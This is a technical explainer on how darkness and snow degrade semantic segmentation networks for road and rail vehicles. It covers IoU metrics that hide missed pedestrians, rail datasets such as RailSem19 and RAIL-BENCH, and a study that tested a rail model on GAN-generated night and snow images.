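# How night and snow degrade semantic segmentation, and what missed objects mean for rail and road safety

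## Semantic segmentation, its accuracy measures, and what darkness and snow change in an image

Semantic segmentation is the computer vision task of assigning one class label, such as road, rail track, human or car, to every pixel of an image. An automated car, train or tram can use the result to find the road or track ahead and anything on it. The neural networks that now perform this task are trained on hand-labelled photographs, most of which show streets in clear daylight. They lose accuracy in darkness and in snow, and the loss differs greatly between classes.

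### From a photograph to a map of labels

The network takes in a colour photograph, stored as red, green and blue values for each pixel, and outputs a map of the same height and width with one class at each position (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, in the Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). In many networks, an encoder condenses the image into a much coarser grid of numerical features, and a decoder expands the grid to full size again. In FCN-16, an early network of this kind, the encoder cuts the resolution to one sixteenth, and simple interpolation cannot recover much of the lost detail, according to *Semantic segmentation with coarse annotations* (2025). Each cell of such a grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 in all, while a distant pedestrian 5 pixels wide and 20 tall covers 100. Newer decoders have trainable parts and do better, but they still have to reconstruct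 small objects from coarse features.

For each pixel, the last layer of the network outputs a probability for every class on a fixed list, and the program selects the most probable one. Training lowers the cross-entropy, which for a single pixel equals −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct class. This is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 4.6 if p is 0.01. The training program averages this value over all pixels, so the classes that fill most of the picture also have the most influence on training.

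Cityscapes is the usual training set for street scenes. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) describe it in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. They recorded it from a car in 50 cities, mostly German, in spring, summer and autumn. Their annotators labelled 5,000 images in fine detail, which took over an hour and a half per image on average. The team scores 19 classes. They deliberately recorded no heavy rain or snow because they thought such weather needs specialised techniques and datasets.

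An ordinary segmentation network has to give every pixel a class from the fixed list, because its probabilities over that list add up to one. If it fails to recognise a person, that person's pixels go to some other class, perhaps road or vegetation. The label map also does not separate individuals, so two people standing close together form a single patch of "human". Object detectors, which are also common, draw a rectangle around each object they find and attach a class and a confidence, so a tester can count how many of the people in a scene have a rectangle. The main reason to use segmentation instead is that rectangles describe the course of a track or the edge of a road poorly. But a tester then has to infer the missed people from pixel counts, and the standard counts are bad at showing them.

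### Intersection over union and the people it hides

The standard measure for one class is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) counts the pixels of the class that the network labelled correctly. FP (false positives) counts the pixels it wrongly assigned to the class, and FN (false negatives) counts the pixels of the class it assigned to something else. Testers usually add up each count over the whole dataset and calculate the class's IoU once from the totals. The mean IoU (mIoU) is the unweighted average of the IoUs of all classes.

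Suppose a test set contains eleven people. One stands near the camera and covers 20,000 pixels, and the other ten are far away and cover 100 pixels each. The network labels the near person perfectly and misses the other ten. TP is 20,000, FN is 1,000 and FP is zero, so the IoU for people is 20,000 / 21,000, or about 0.95, which is an excellent score even though the network missed ten of the eleven people.

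Real datasets contain size differences like those in this example. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) shows one car that covers about 1,000 pixels and another, in the same dataset, whose front wheel alone covers about 600,000. The paper proposes computing the IoU separately for each image, or for each object where the labels distinguish individual objects, and then averaging the results. Cordts and colleagues had already suggested a similar measure for Cityscapes, the instance-level IoU (iIoU). It multiplies each true-positive and false-negative pixel by the average object size of the class divided by the size of the object the pixel belongs to, so that every person carries the same total weight.

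How much these alternatives help depends on where the people are. The table shows the example for images of two million pixels in which the network makes no other mistake.

| Score | All eleven people in one image | Each person in a separate image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy (share of all pixels labelled correctly) | 99.95% | over 99.99% |
| IoU for people, whole dataset | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| IoU for people, averaged over images | 0.95 | 0.09 |
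| IoU for people, averaged over individuals | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When accuracy is averaged over images, missing a person lowers the score noticeably if they are alone in the picture, but only slightly if they stand behind somebody larger. Only scoring each person separately shows the failure in both cases, and this requires labels that many datasets lack.

Pixel accuracy is the least informative of the four for safety. Singh, Nihal and Hoskere (2026), who present *PixelUp*, a method for sharpening the coarse features of large vision networks, report that one model scored 94.97% pixel accuracy but 68.16% mIoU on Cityscapes. The gap exists because five classes (road, building, vegetation, sky and car) cover 91% of the pixels. People cover 1.41%, traffic signs 0.59% and trains 0.11%. The researchers scored square crops from the middle of each image, so the shares in the full images may differ somewhat.

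The mIoU corrects for this by giving traffic signs as much weight as road. Within a class, however, large objects still count for more than small ones. The mIoU also changes little when a single class fails. The model in *PixelUp* has an IoU of 73.2% for people. If that fell to zero and the other 18 classes stayed the same, the mIoU would drop by less than four points, to about 64.3%. That is only slightly more than the 3.2 points by which the method beats its closest competitor. A loss of four points can therefore mean a small decline across all classes or a network that no longer detects people. The mIoU also does not distinguish between a person mislabelled as a rider and one mislabelled as road, but a later variant, Safe mIoU, does.

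An average over images can also hide the images on which a network fails. Wang and colleagues trained 15 networks on 12 datasets and also computed the score on the worst 1% of images for each class. On one dataset of everyday scenes, the networks averaged between 46% and 60% over all images, but all scored zero on the worst 1%. They identified difficult lighting and small objects as among the reasons most networks do badly on certain images.

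### What darkness does to the picture

A camera pixel measures light by collecting photons during the exposure. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N photons varies by roughly the square root of N. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons by day has an uncertainty of about 100, or 1%. If it collects 100 at night, the uncertainty is about 10, or 10%, and the electronics add more noise. The difference in brightness between a dark coat and the dark asphalt behind it can be smaller than this noise.

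The camera can compensate for low light by amplifying the signal or exposing for longer. Amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs whatever moves. In a thirtieth of a second, a tram at 50 km/h travels 46 centimetres. The blur is worst for things that are close and off to the side, and it makes outlines less distinct.

Headlights and street lights light parts of the scene and leave the rest nearly black. An oncoming headlight pushes the pixels around it to their maximum value, and light scattering in the lens or windscreen spreads a haze over the surrounding area. Colours shift towards the tint of the nearest lamp, and in dim areas noise makes the ratio of red to green to blue unreliable.

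Researchers broadly agree on this list. *Dark Model Adaptation* (Dai and Van Gool, 2018) states that the structure, texture and colour needed for recognition are sometimes absent at night or disturbed by artificial light, and that camera noise and motion blur degrade the image further. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, adds reduced colour fidelity, and *IAF-Net* (2026), on finding the road surface at night, adds reduced contrast. These descriptions are mostly problem statements in papers about other topics, and none of the papers measures how much of the lost accuracy each effect causes.

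Some indirect evidence suggests that the effects should be kept apart. *Seeing Roads Through Words* (2026) describes a network that combines an ordinary camera with a thermal one and adjusts the combination to a verbal description of the lighting. The network reached an mIoU of 59.2% when the only descriptions were "day" and "night", and it did best with a scale of five lighting conditions. The paper's explanation is that "night" covers both pitch darkness and headlight glare. A single accuracy figure for "night" may therefore average over conditions as different as a lit city street and an unlit rural line.

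### What snow does to the picture

Snow causes a different problem from darkness, because by day there is usually plenty of light. Lying snow hides boundaries such as lane markings and the kerb between road and pavement. On a railway, it covers the sleepers and ballast, and sometimes the rails. Surfaces that differed in colour and texture become a single white surface. Snow also settles on car roofs, branches and the faces of signs, which changes how these objects look even when they remain visible.

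A falling snowflake close to the lens can cover a distant pedestrian entirely, while many flakes farther away lower contrast like a bright veil. At night, headlights illuminate the flakes, so the effects of darkness and snow combine. A person in dark clothing may stand out better against snow than against asphalt, but a camera that sets its exposure for a bright white scene will render dark objects even darker.

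*LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a network design for bad weather, measured one difference between snow and night. It compared clear and degraded images to see whether the red, green and blue values changed together. The correlation between the colour channels was above 0.8 in fog, rain and snow, which fits a greyish veil over the scene, but about 0.5 at night. These figures are averages and only weak evidence. As the paper points out, nobody can photograph the same moving traffic in two kinds of weather at once, so any such comparison relies on synthetic weather or imperfectly matched photographs. The measurement also doesn't apply to kerbs that can no longer be seen. Still, it suggests that a remedy for snow may not work at night.

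### Why daytime training misleads the network

A segmentation network learns whatever regularities connect appearance with class in its training images. In daylight, the sky is bright and at the top of the image, asphalt is grey and fairly smooth, and a pavement begins at a kerb. These regularities nearly always hold in Cityscapes, so training on it does not penalise a network for relying on them. But at night the sky can be the darkest part of the image, and a snow-covered road is white. The mismatch between the images a network was trained on and those it processes in use is called domain shift.

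Even ordinary weather slightly changes a network's accuracy. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on part of Cityscapes and found that it scored 3.8 percentage points higher on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set. They suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days was the reason, and a further test on images from cold days showed a gain of 4.5 points.

Darkness lowers accuracy far more. Dai and Van Gool took RefineNet, a public network trained on Cityscapes, and ran it without changes on 50 night images of Swiss streets. Its mIoU was 35.2%. The weakest of the networks that Cordts and colleagues listed in 2016 reached 56.1% on daytime images, although the comparison is rough because the streets and the networks differ. *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool,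 2019) reports 31.5% for the same network on the same 50 night images. The difference presumably comes from how the test was run or scored, so gaps of three or four points between papers may not mean much.

Darkness and snow can degrade segmentation by making objects look unfamiliar or by removing information from the image. More training can in principle repair only the first problem. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) tested detectors rather than segmentation networks, but its results help separate the two causes. A sign detector trained only on daytime images scored 5.31% at night, on a scale where 100% is perfect. Its performance recovered when night images were added to the training, even when there were no more of them than daytime images, so the extra quantity of data was not the cause. Many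 of the signs must therefore have been recognisable in the night images, but the daytime images had not taught the detector what to look for.

Rare and small classes are the most vulnerable to either kind of damage. A rare class offers few pixels to learn from, and small objects also lose detail in the network's coarse internal grid. Cordts and colleagues measured this loss of detail by reducing the correct labels to one sixteenth of their resolution, enlarging them again and scoring the result as if a network had produced it. The coarser resolution alone, without recognition errors or poor light, lowered the IoU to 84.6% and the iIoU, which gives small objects full weight, to 70.8%.

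Blur does more damage to small objects because their outlines are long relative to their area. If a near person of 100 by 200 pixels loses one pixel along every edge, 97% of the area remains. If the distant pedestrian, at 5 by 20 pixels, loses the same, 54% remains. Context also helps with large surfaces such as the road, which fills the lower half of nearly every picture, so a network can label it fairly well from position alone. Position is less useful for finding people, who may stand anywhere.

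Rarity and small size each make a class harder to segment, and small size seems to matter more. In the *PixelUp* results, trains cover only 0.11% of the pixels but still reach an IoU of 78.2%, and buses reach 85.5%. Poles cover more than ten times as many pixels as trains but reach only 31.8%. Shape is a likely reason, because almost all of a thin object lies near its boundary, where the model is weaker. Singh and colleagues report an mIoU of 54.0% for pixels within four pixels of a class boundary, against 68.2% for the whole image. All of these figures come from daytime images, so they show which classes are already weak by day but not how quickly each one declines after dark.

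### Pixels that nobody can label

Some regions of a night image are so dark or overexposed that a person cannot tell what they show. Cityscapes annotators label unclear regions "void", and these regions don't count toward the score. Dai and Van Gool followed the same rule for their 50 night images. The rule is harmless in daylight, but at night it removes the hardest parts of the image from the test. A pedestrian in a black patch does not count as missed, because the patch is labeled void.

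Sakaridis and colleagues tried to close this gap with the Dark Zurich dataset, for which they drove the same routes by day, at twilight and at night. The annotator first labels the regions of a night image that she can identify with certainty and marks the rest as invalid. She then sees a daytime photograph of the same place and labels as many of the invalid regions as she can. In the 151 test images, 56.7 million of the 272.2 million labelled pixels (21%) were invalid, meaning that annotators could not identify them with certainty from the night image alone. ACDC, a later dataset of street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, uses a similar two-stage procedure.

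The daytime photograph helps annotators identify buildings, road and sky in the night image, but it can't help them identify a pedestrian standing in shadow, because that person isn't in the daytime photograph. Regions that are still unclear after the second look stay unlabelled and unscored. Published night scores for people therefore cover only those an annotator could make out, and the real miss rate is probably higher.

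Labelling errors limit training as well as testing, because a network learns the mistakes in its training labels. BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, has 345 night images with dense labels, and Sakaridis and colleagues found severe errors in about 70% of them, with sky often marked as building. Even careful labelling is less consistent in the dark. Two annotators of Dark Zurich agreed on 93.5% of the labelled pixels, against 96% in the corresponding check for Cityscapes, though the checks covered only 20 and 30 images respectively.

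Sakaridis and colleagues also changed the scoring so that a network may output "invalid" wherever its highest class probability falls below a threshold. This output counts as correct where the annotator could not identify the region either, and as an error where the annotator could. With the best threshold, their three networks scored about 3 points higher than when they had to assign a class everywhere. The gain is modest, but being able to abstain matters for safety because a driving system can slow down for a patch marked as unknown, while it has no reason to slow down for a pedestrian labelled "road".

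### The conditions a system is meant for

An automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) specifies the conditions in which the vehicle must work properly, such as light, weather, speed and type of route. A tram's ODD might be lit city streets by day and night without snowfall, and a freight train's might be fenced track in any season.

The ODD determines which test results are relevant. If it includes unlit track at night, even a high mIoU on Cityscapes doesn't show that the perception system is good enough. Poor accuracy in falling snow is not a defect if the ODD excludes snow, but the vehicle must reliably detect when snow starts and respond safely, for example by slowing down, stopping or handing over to a driver. Narrowing the ODD is also difficult for a railway, which has to keep to its timetable in winter.

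## Rail image datasets and their coverage of night and snow

Measuring how often a segmentation network misses people on a railway at night requires night images taken from trains, with the pixels of every person marked. Very little public data of this kind exists. RailSem19, the usual dataset for segmenting rail scenes, contains some night and snow images, but its makers published no count of them. Most newer rail datasets mark people with rectangles, which suit object detectors better than segmentation networks.

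### RailSem19 and its reference scores

*RailSem19* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2019) presented the first public dataset for understanding scenes from a train's point of view. Its images come from over 350 hours of video that rail enthusiasts filmed in drivers' cabs, in 530 sequences covering 38 countries and all four seasons. Software reduced about half a million frames to 60,000 by removing near-duplicates and favouring frames in which crossings, platforms and switches appear large. The team discarded about 80% of these by eye and eventually released 8,500 images. No step selected for images with people, and only 6.0% of the released images, about 510, contain any.

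The dataset has 19 scored classes. Most match Cityscapes classes so that developers can reuse networks trained on road scenes, and the others cover rails, tracks and the track bed. Some labelling choices matter for safety. Bicycles and motorcycles are labelled "void" and have no score of their own. Buffer stops, the barriers at the end of a track, share a class with buildings, so a network can score perfectly without distinguishing the two.

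To provide a reference score, Zendel and colleagues trained the FRRN-B network on Cityscapes and then on 3,000 RailSem19 images. It reached an mIoU of 57.6% on 500 further images. The table shows the classes that matter most here, with sky and rails for comparison.

| Class | Images that contain it | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 94.5% | 94.7% |
| Raised rail | 87.2% | 71.5% |
| On-rail vehicle | 15.4% | 62.8% |
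| Car | 13.8% | 50.6% |
| Human | 6.0% | 46.7% |
| Traffic light | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| Traffic sign | 32.3% | 32.5% |
| Truck or bus | 4.6% | 20.7% |

Signs appear in five times as many images as people do, yet their IoU is 14 points lower. This fits the pattern in Cityscapes, where small size lowers a class's IoU more than rarity does. The network also processed images at only 512 by 512 pixels. Shrinking a 1,920 by 1,080 frame to that size reduces a pedestrian's width from 5 pixels to less than 1.5.

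The score for people is based on very little data. If the test images have the same mix as the whole dataset, about 30 of the 500 contain people, so a different random draw could probably change the score by several points.

The share of pixels that people cover is harder to determine. Zendel and colleagues report that people cover 0.5% of all pixels, on-rail vehicles 3.3% and traffic signs 0.2%. But their figures for all classes add up to 113%, and their median for people is above zero even though 94% of the images contain nobody. Each figure is probably an average over only the images that contain that class. In that case, people cover about 0.03% of the whole dataset, on-rail vehicles 0.5% and signs 0.06%. These shares are rough, because this interpretation still leaves some pixels unaccounted for, but the share for people is far below the 1.41% in the Cityscapes crops.

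### Labels from a road network

Labelling every pixel by hand is expensive, so the RailSem19 team hand-labelled mainly what road datasets lacked. Annotators traced each rail as a curve, outlined every rail vehicle and platform, and put rectangles around rail signs, signals and switches. They outlined people and cars only where these covered part of a rail, which gave outlines of 234 single people, 62 groups and 172 cars. A program widened the curves into strips and added the track and its bed. For the rest of the image, it used labels from a segmentation network trained on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs. The team checked all of these automatic labels and corrected the faults they found.

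The network trained on road images therefore labeled the people waiting on platforms or walking beside the track, unless an inspector changed the label. This may work well by day, but in the dark such a network misses more people, and inspectors are also more likely to overlook the missing labels. Zendel and colleagues didn't measure how often either happens.

If a dark image shows ten people of equal size but the ground truth contains only six, a network that finds the same six gets an IoU of 1.0 for people. A better network that finds all ten gets 0.6, because the other four count as false positives. A test with such labels can therefore rank the more dangerous network first. Training on them also trains a network to classify people in shadow as background. Inaccurate outlines, by contrast, lower the score even for a good network, so the published 46.7% could be too high or too low.

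Where the road network recognised a sign in at least half of the hand-drawn rectangle, the program labelled only the overlap as sign. Otherwise it labelled the entire rectangle. A round sign fills 79% of the square around it, so a network that outlines the sign perfectly would score only 0.79 against a square label. Whole-rectangle labels are presumably more common at night, when the road network recognises fewer signs. On-rail vehicles don't have this problem, because people outlined all of them by hand.

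In one experiment on vegetation, RailSem19's labelling rules strongly affected what a network learned. Grass between the rails usually has a track label in RailSem19, because track classes take priority there. In *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, which presents a set of standard tests for rail perception, Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) trained DeepLabV3+, a common segmentation network, on RailSem19 and scored it against masks they had refined by hand. Its IoU for vegetation was 84.7% over the whole image but only 16.7% between the rails. Training on the refined masks raised these scores to 90.0% and 60.3%.

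The figures for the area between the rails come from only 65 images, but the gap is too large for sampling error to explain. A small obstacle that no annotator outlined could be labelled as track in the same way. RailSem19 has a general "rail-occluder" label for objects that cover a rail, which should reduce this problem.

### Tests of rail segmentation in poor light

In *A Dynamic Approach for Railway Semantic Segmentation*, Alexandrescu and Manole (2022) separated dark RailSem19 images from bright ones. They trained U-Net, a widely used encoder-decoder network, on a mixture of the two to decide only whether each pixel belongs to a rail, then scored it on each kind separately. The IoU for rails was 0.57 on bright images and 0.53 on dark ones.

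In a second run, they darkened training images at random by subtracting 80 from each brightness value, out of a maximum of 255. The IoU on dark images rose to 0.54 and the day score stayed the same. The small gain is unsurprising because subtraction doesn't add the sensor noise, headlight glare or blur found in night images.

Little can be concluded from the U-Net losing only four points when RefineNet lost far more on night streets. The U-Net had seen dark images in training, whereas RefineNet had not. Rails are also unusually easy to segment, since they start at the bottom of nearly every picture and the headlights shine on them. The sample of dark images is small as well. Alexandrescu and Manole report 405 in total, but their counts for training and validation contradict this, apparently because two figures were swapped. If so, 324 dark images were used for training and only 81 for scoring.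 They don't define "dark", and the category may include tunnels.

The experiment did not test segmentation of people, vehicles or signs, because the network had no such classes. The background scored 0.97 in both conditions, so the mIoU fell only from 0.77 to 0.75. The paper's claim to have outperformed Zendel and colleagues also depends on averaging. Alexandrescu and Manole had a best IoU of 0.64 for rails, but they compared their mIoU of 0.81, which includes the easy background, with the earlier team's 71.5% for raised rails alone.

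*WaveCRNet* (2025), from Beihang University, describes a network designed for severe weather, low light and tunnels on railways. It uses a wavelet transform, which splits an image into coarse structure and fine detail at several scales, to guide the network towards object boundaries. The abstract gives an mIoU of 63.7% on RailSem19, averaged over all classes and conditions, at 87 images per second. It gives no separate figures for night, snow or people, so an overall gain could come entirely from clear daytime images.

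The score is also hard to compare with the 57.6% from 2019. WildDash's *RailSem19* download page has no fixed test set or public ranking, so each group splits the images in its own way. Zendel and colleagues tested on 500 images, while one of Alexandrescu and Manole's comparisons used 3,500.

### Newer datasets mark people with boxes

German railway organisations have produced most of the newer data. For *OSDaR23*, Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues (2023) mounted colour and infrared cameras, laser scanners and a radar on a maintenance vehicle and recorded in and around Hamburg. A larger successor, OSDaR26, followed in 2026. RailGoerl24 contains staged scenes of people in danger at a test centre in Görlitz, and its data record, *Görlitz Rail Test Center CV Dataset 2024 (RailGoerl24)*, lists 33,556 rectangles around people. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail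 Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection that the infrastructure company DB InfraGO provides on request. The European project R2DATO released a small set from the German and French railways in June 2026, and *D7.6* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2026) documents it.

| Dataset | Size | Labels for people in camera images | Light and weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSDaR23 | 1,534 time steps | Rectangles | September 2021, no breakdown |
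| OSDaR26 | 15,646 time steps | Similar to OSDaR23 | No breakdown from Bätz and colleagues |
| RailGoerl24 | 12,205 images | Rectangles | One day in April 2024 |
| DB InfraGO collection | 88 minutes | Mainly boxes | No breakdown |
| R2DATO, real images | 8 scenes | Boxes | One night scene, some rain |
| RAIL-BENCH, objects and rails | 2,500 images | Rectangles | Varied weather, no breakdown |

A tester can't calculate a proper IoU for people from rectangles, because a rectangle around a person also contains a lot of background. *RailGoerl24* (2025), the paper on the Görlitz data, lists several older datasets with closer outlines, including RailVID, which consists of infrared images from urban railways. Infrared cameras are useful at night, but their results don't carry over to ordinary colour cameras.

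RAIL-BENCH is a better test than RailSem19 because its organisers keep the test labels secret and rank submissions on public scoreboards, which KIT's *RAIL-BENCH* page has linked to since June 2026. Its five tasks are finding rails, detecting objects, segmenting vegetation, tracking people and estimating the train's own movement. Vegetation is the only segmentation task, so people and trains have no pixel masks. The detection task sorts objects into easy, moderate and hard by their size and how much of them is hidden, but not by light or weather.

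In the baseline tests, training on rail images improved detection even of ordinary objects. Bätz and colleagues measured average precision (AP), which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. They counted a predicted rectangle as correct if its IoU with the true one was at least 0.5. DINO-DETR, a detector trained on everyday photographs, scored 54.5% for people, 34.7% for trains and 31.5% for road vehicles. Further training on RAIL-BENCH images raised these scores to 71.2%, 48.4% and 45.5%. The scores are averages over whatever mix of conditions the test set contains. The organisers already have the secret labels, so they could add detection scores for night and snow with fairly little work by tagging the 500 test images.

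More rail data doesn't always help, though. Neumaier and colleagues report that further training on OSDaR23 lowered a detector's average precision for people from 0.345 to 0.281 on the German part of the R2DATO set. For trains, it rose from zero to 0.027, which is still close to useless. Both datasets come from German railways, so differences between recordings can matter a lot even without night or snow. However, the test covered only four scenes, with 93 different people and 13 trains.

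Tagiew and colleagues list weather and time of day among the requirements for a rail dataset, and they cite median distances at which human drivers notice things on the track. The median for a person is 240 metres by day but less than 60 metres at night, even if the person wears a safety jacket. A dataset with distances and lighting labels would allow a direct comparison with those figures. OSDaR23 has the sensors for such a comparison, but its published statistics count objects by class only. Its recordings were made in Hamburg in September, so they provide little evidence about snow.

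*TWIST* (Ali, Stenger and colleagues, 2026) collects real images of trains at night and in snow, rain and fog, taken across several seasons. The dataset is designed for systems that detect trains, so it may help with missed on-rail vehicles but not with missed people.

### Synthetic rail images

Computer-generated scenes avoid the labelling problem because the program that renders them can label each pixel by object, however dark the image is. Diotallevi and colleagues describe SynDRA, a set of 6,572 photorealistic rail images with exact pixel labels, and note that its makers can easily extend it with new scenarios. SynRailObs, another synthetic set, focuses on obstacles. The R2DATO release also includes simulated runs on a virtual copy of a Hamburg commuter line, with a van, a trolley, a rock and pallets on the track.

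Simulated images can show that a network fails when the light drops and nothing else changes, which no real recording can do. How far the result applies to a real railway depends on how well the software imitates sensor noise, glare and snow on the lens. The R2DATO team deliberately reduced the quality of its simulated sensors to keep the simulation stable. Checking how realistic a simulation is requires real night and snow images, which are scarce.

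### What the real images can support

Published experiments suggest that a network can still find rails in the dark if its training included dark images. Networks segment people and signs poorly in RailSem19's mixed conditions, although the labels contain an unknown amount of error. No published figure from these datasets measures the share of people or vehicles that a segmentation network misses at night or in snow.

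Even with perfect labels, a test with few people cannot establish a low miss rate. If a network finds all n people in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, when n is large. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore requires finding about 300 different people without a miss. The night scene in R2DATO appears to be the German recording made shortly before midnight, which contains four people. A network could find all four and still have a true miss rate of up to 53% at the same confidence level. Labelling the same four people in successive frames adds little evidence because the frames are so alike.

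RailSem19 offers somewhat more, with 405 dark images. If people are as common in these as in the rest, about 24 of them contain somebody. If each of those showed one person and a model missed none, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 12%. On-rail vehicles, whose labels are hand-drawn, should appear in about 60 of the dark images, which gives a limit of around 5%. These rough estimates assume that none of the images were used in training. There may also be more dark images among the 5,000 that Alexandrescu and Manole left out. There is no count of snow images, so the same estimates can't be made for snow.

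Much of this looks fixable with ordinary effort. Annotators could tag all 8,500 images by light and weather, then outline every person in the dark and snowy ones by hand. They would also have to search the images that supposedly contain nobody, because any people the road network missed would be there. Even then, the total would probably be too small to support a strong safety claim. Siemens researchers instead trained a network called PSPNet on RailSem19 and tested it on artificially generated night and snow versions of rail scenes.

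## A rail-scene model tested on generated night and snow images

The most direct evidence on how night affects the segmentation of vehicles and people on a railway comes from a short Siemens paper, *Towards Scenario-based Safety Validation for Autonomous Trains with Deep Generative Models* (2023). Decker, Bhattarai and Lebacher trained PSPNet on RailSem19 and tested it on photographs that a second neural network had redrawn as night or snow scenes. On the night images, IoU fell from 0.73 to 0.17 for on-rail vehicles and from 0.62 to 0.32 for people. But the redrawing visibly damaged some images of people, cars and buildings, so part of the fall is probably due to that damage, and the paper doesn't measure how much.

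Redrawing is useful because it keeps every person, vehicle and rail in place, so the original labels still apply. Ideally, only the light or weather changes, and a tester could then use the same scenes to test the conditions in a train's ODD one at a time.

### How the generator redraws a scene

The redrawing network is pix2pixHD, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis and Semantic Manipulation with Conditional GANs*, designed to turn label maps into photographs. It is a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G draws a picture from a label map s, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a picture is a real photograph belonging to that map. In its basic form, the training objective is

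min over G, max over D: E[log D(s, x)] + E[log(1 − D(s, G(s, z)))]

where x is the real photograph, z describes its style and E is the average over the training data. D learns to raise this value by telling real pictures from generated ones, and G learns to lower it by producing pictures that D accepts. The published version uses a least-squares variant of this objective and three discriminators that examine the picture at different scales.

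The generator needs the style z because a label map shows where the trees are but not whether they are green, snow-covered or dark. A third network, the encoder, computes a few numbers for each pixel of the real photograph, then averages them over each object. Wang, Liu and colleagues used three numbers per object. Decker and colleagues kept the default implementation, so they presumably did the same. RailSem19's pixel labels don't separate individuals, so all the people in an image probably share one set of numbers. Three numbers can roughly describe an object's brightness and colour. The generator has to produce the other details, such as the shape of a coat or the windows of a tram, from the outline alone.

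To find style vectors for night, the researchers ran the trained encoder over the training images and collected the vectors for each class. They grouped these with k-means, an algorithm that starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors and repeats until the groups stop changing. With k = 10, the sky class had separate centres for cloudy, sunny and night skies. Wang, Liu and colleagues also used k = 10, so the value shouldn't be read as a count of weather types on railways.

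To make a night version, the program keeps the label map, replaces the sky's style vector with the night centre, and has the generator redraw the whole image. For snow, it replaces the style vectors of all classes with the centres that look most like snowfall. The paper illustrates this for vegetation, terrain, sky, track and trackbed.

This procedure limits what the test images can show. In the night version, only the sky receives a night style, while the style vectors for people, vehicles and ground still come from the original photograph. The generator therefore combines a night sky with people whose vectors encode daylight, a combination that would have been rare in its training data. This could explain some of the artifacts, although the paper doesn't examine their cause. All night images also share one sky vector, an average over many real night skies, so the test covers only one kind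 of night sky. Because each style vector applies to a whole class in the picture, the method can whiten a field but can't place a snowflake in front of a particular pedestrian.

The generator also draws only what the label map contains. If RailSem19's labels omit a person in the shadows, the generator paints that area as vegetation or track and the person disappears. This makes the labels fit the redrawn images better than the originals, which is useful for scoring. But the method can't show whether a model misses people and obstacles that the annotators also missed.

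### The test and its scores

Decker and colleagues randomly chose 7,140 of the 8,500 RailSem19 images for training and kept the other 1,360 for testing. PSPNet reached an mIoU of 0.65 on the original test images, somewhat above the reference score from Zendel and colleagues. They then made cloudy, sunny, night and snow versions of the whole test set. If the test images have the same mix of objects as RailSem19 overall, about 210 of them show an on-rail vehicle, 80 a person and 60 a truck or bus. The table gives the IoU for selected classes.

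| Class | Original | Cloudy | Sunny | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-rail vehicle | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Human | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Car | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Truck or bus | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Traffic light | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Building | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Sky | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
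| Rail track | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Raised rail | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Trackbed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The mIoU over all 19 classes is 0.59 for the sunny version and 0.37 for the night version. The score for rail track drops only five points at night, so a developer who looked only at that class might overestimate how well the model works in the dark.

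Traffic lights, signs and trucks score poorly in every version. Signs reach an IoU of only 0.43 on the original images, so their weakness is not specific to night. At night, signs fall to 0.07 and lights to 0.04. Trucks drop from 0.34 to 0.13 in the cloudy version, even though it is not dark.

About 340 of the 405 dark images that Alexandrescu and Manole counted in RailSem19 would have been in PSPNet's randomly chosen training set. Night skies were also common enough to form their own group in the k-means result. The experiment doesn't measure domain shift in the usual sense, where a model trained on daytime images is tested on night images for the first time. Either a few hundred dark images were too few to train the model for night scenes, or the generated night images look different from real ones.

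### What redrawing costs by itself

The cloudy and sunny versions provide a partial check on the generator. PSPNet was trained on plenty of ordinary daylight images, so a change from one kind of daylight to another should barely affect it. Yet the score for people drops 14 points in the sunny version, compared with 30 at night. The score for on-rail vehicles drops 15 points in the sunny version and 56 at night, for cars 9 and 28, and for trucks 23 and 30. The scores for sky and track don't drop in the sunny version.

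These differences match what Decker and colleagues saw in the generated images. They report high quality for images with a lot of sky, vegetation, terrain or rails, and significant artifacts in images with buildings, people and cars. A plausible reason is that the generator had few examples of people to learn from, as did PSPNet. The generated images are therefore least reliable for the classes that matter most for safety.

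Averaging over classes obscures the large losses in some of them. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran a PSPNet on Cityscapes photographs and on pictures that pix2pixHD had generated from the same label maps. The mIoU was 0.686 on the photographs and 0.639 on the generated pictures, and they took the small gap as a sign that the pictures were realistic. The sunny rail images show a similar average loss of six points, but this includes the losses of 14 points for people and 23 for trucks.

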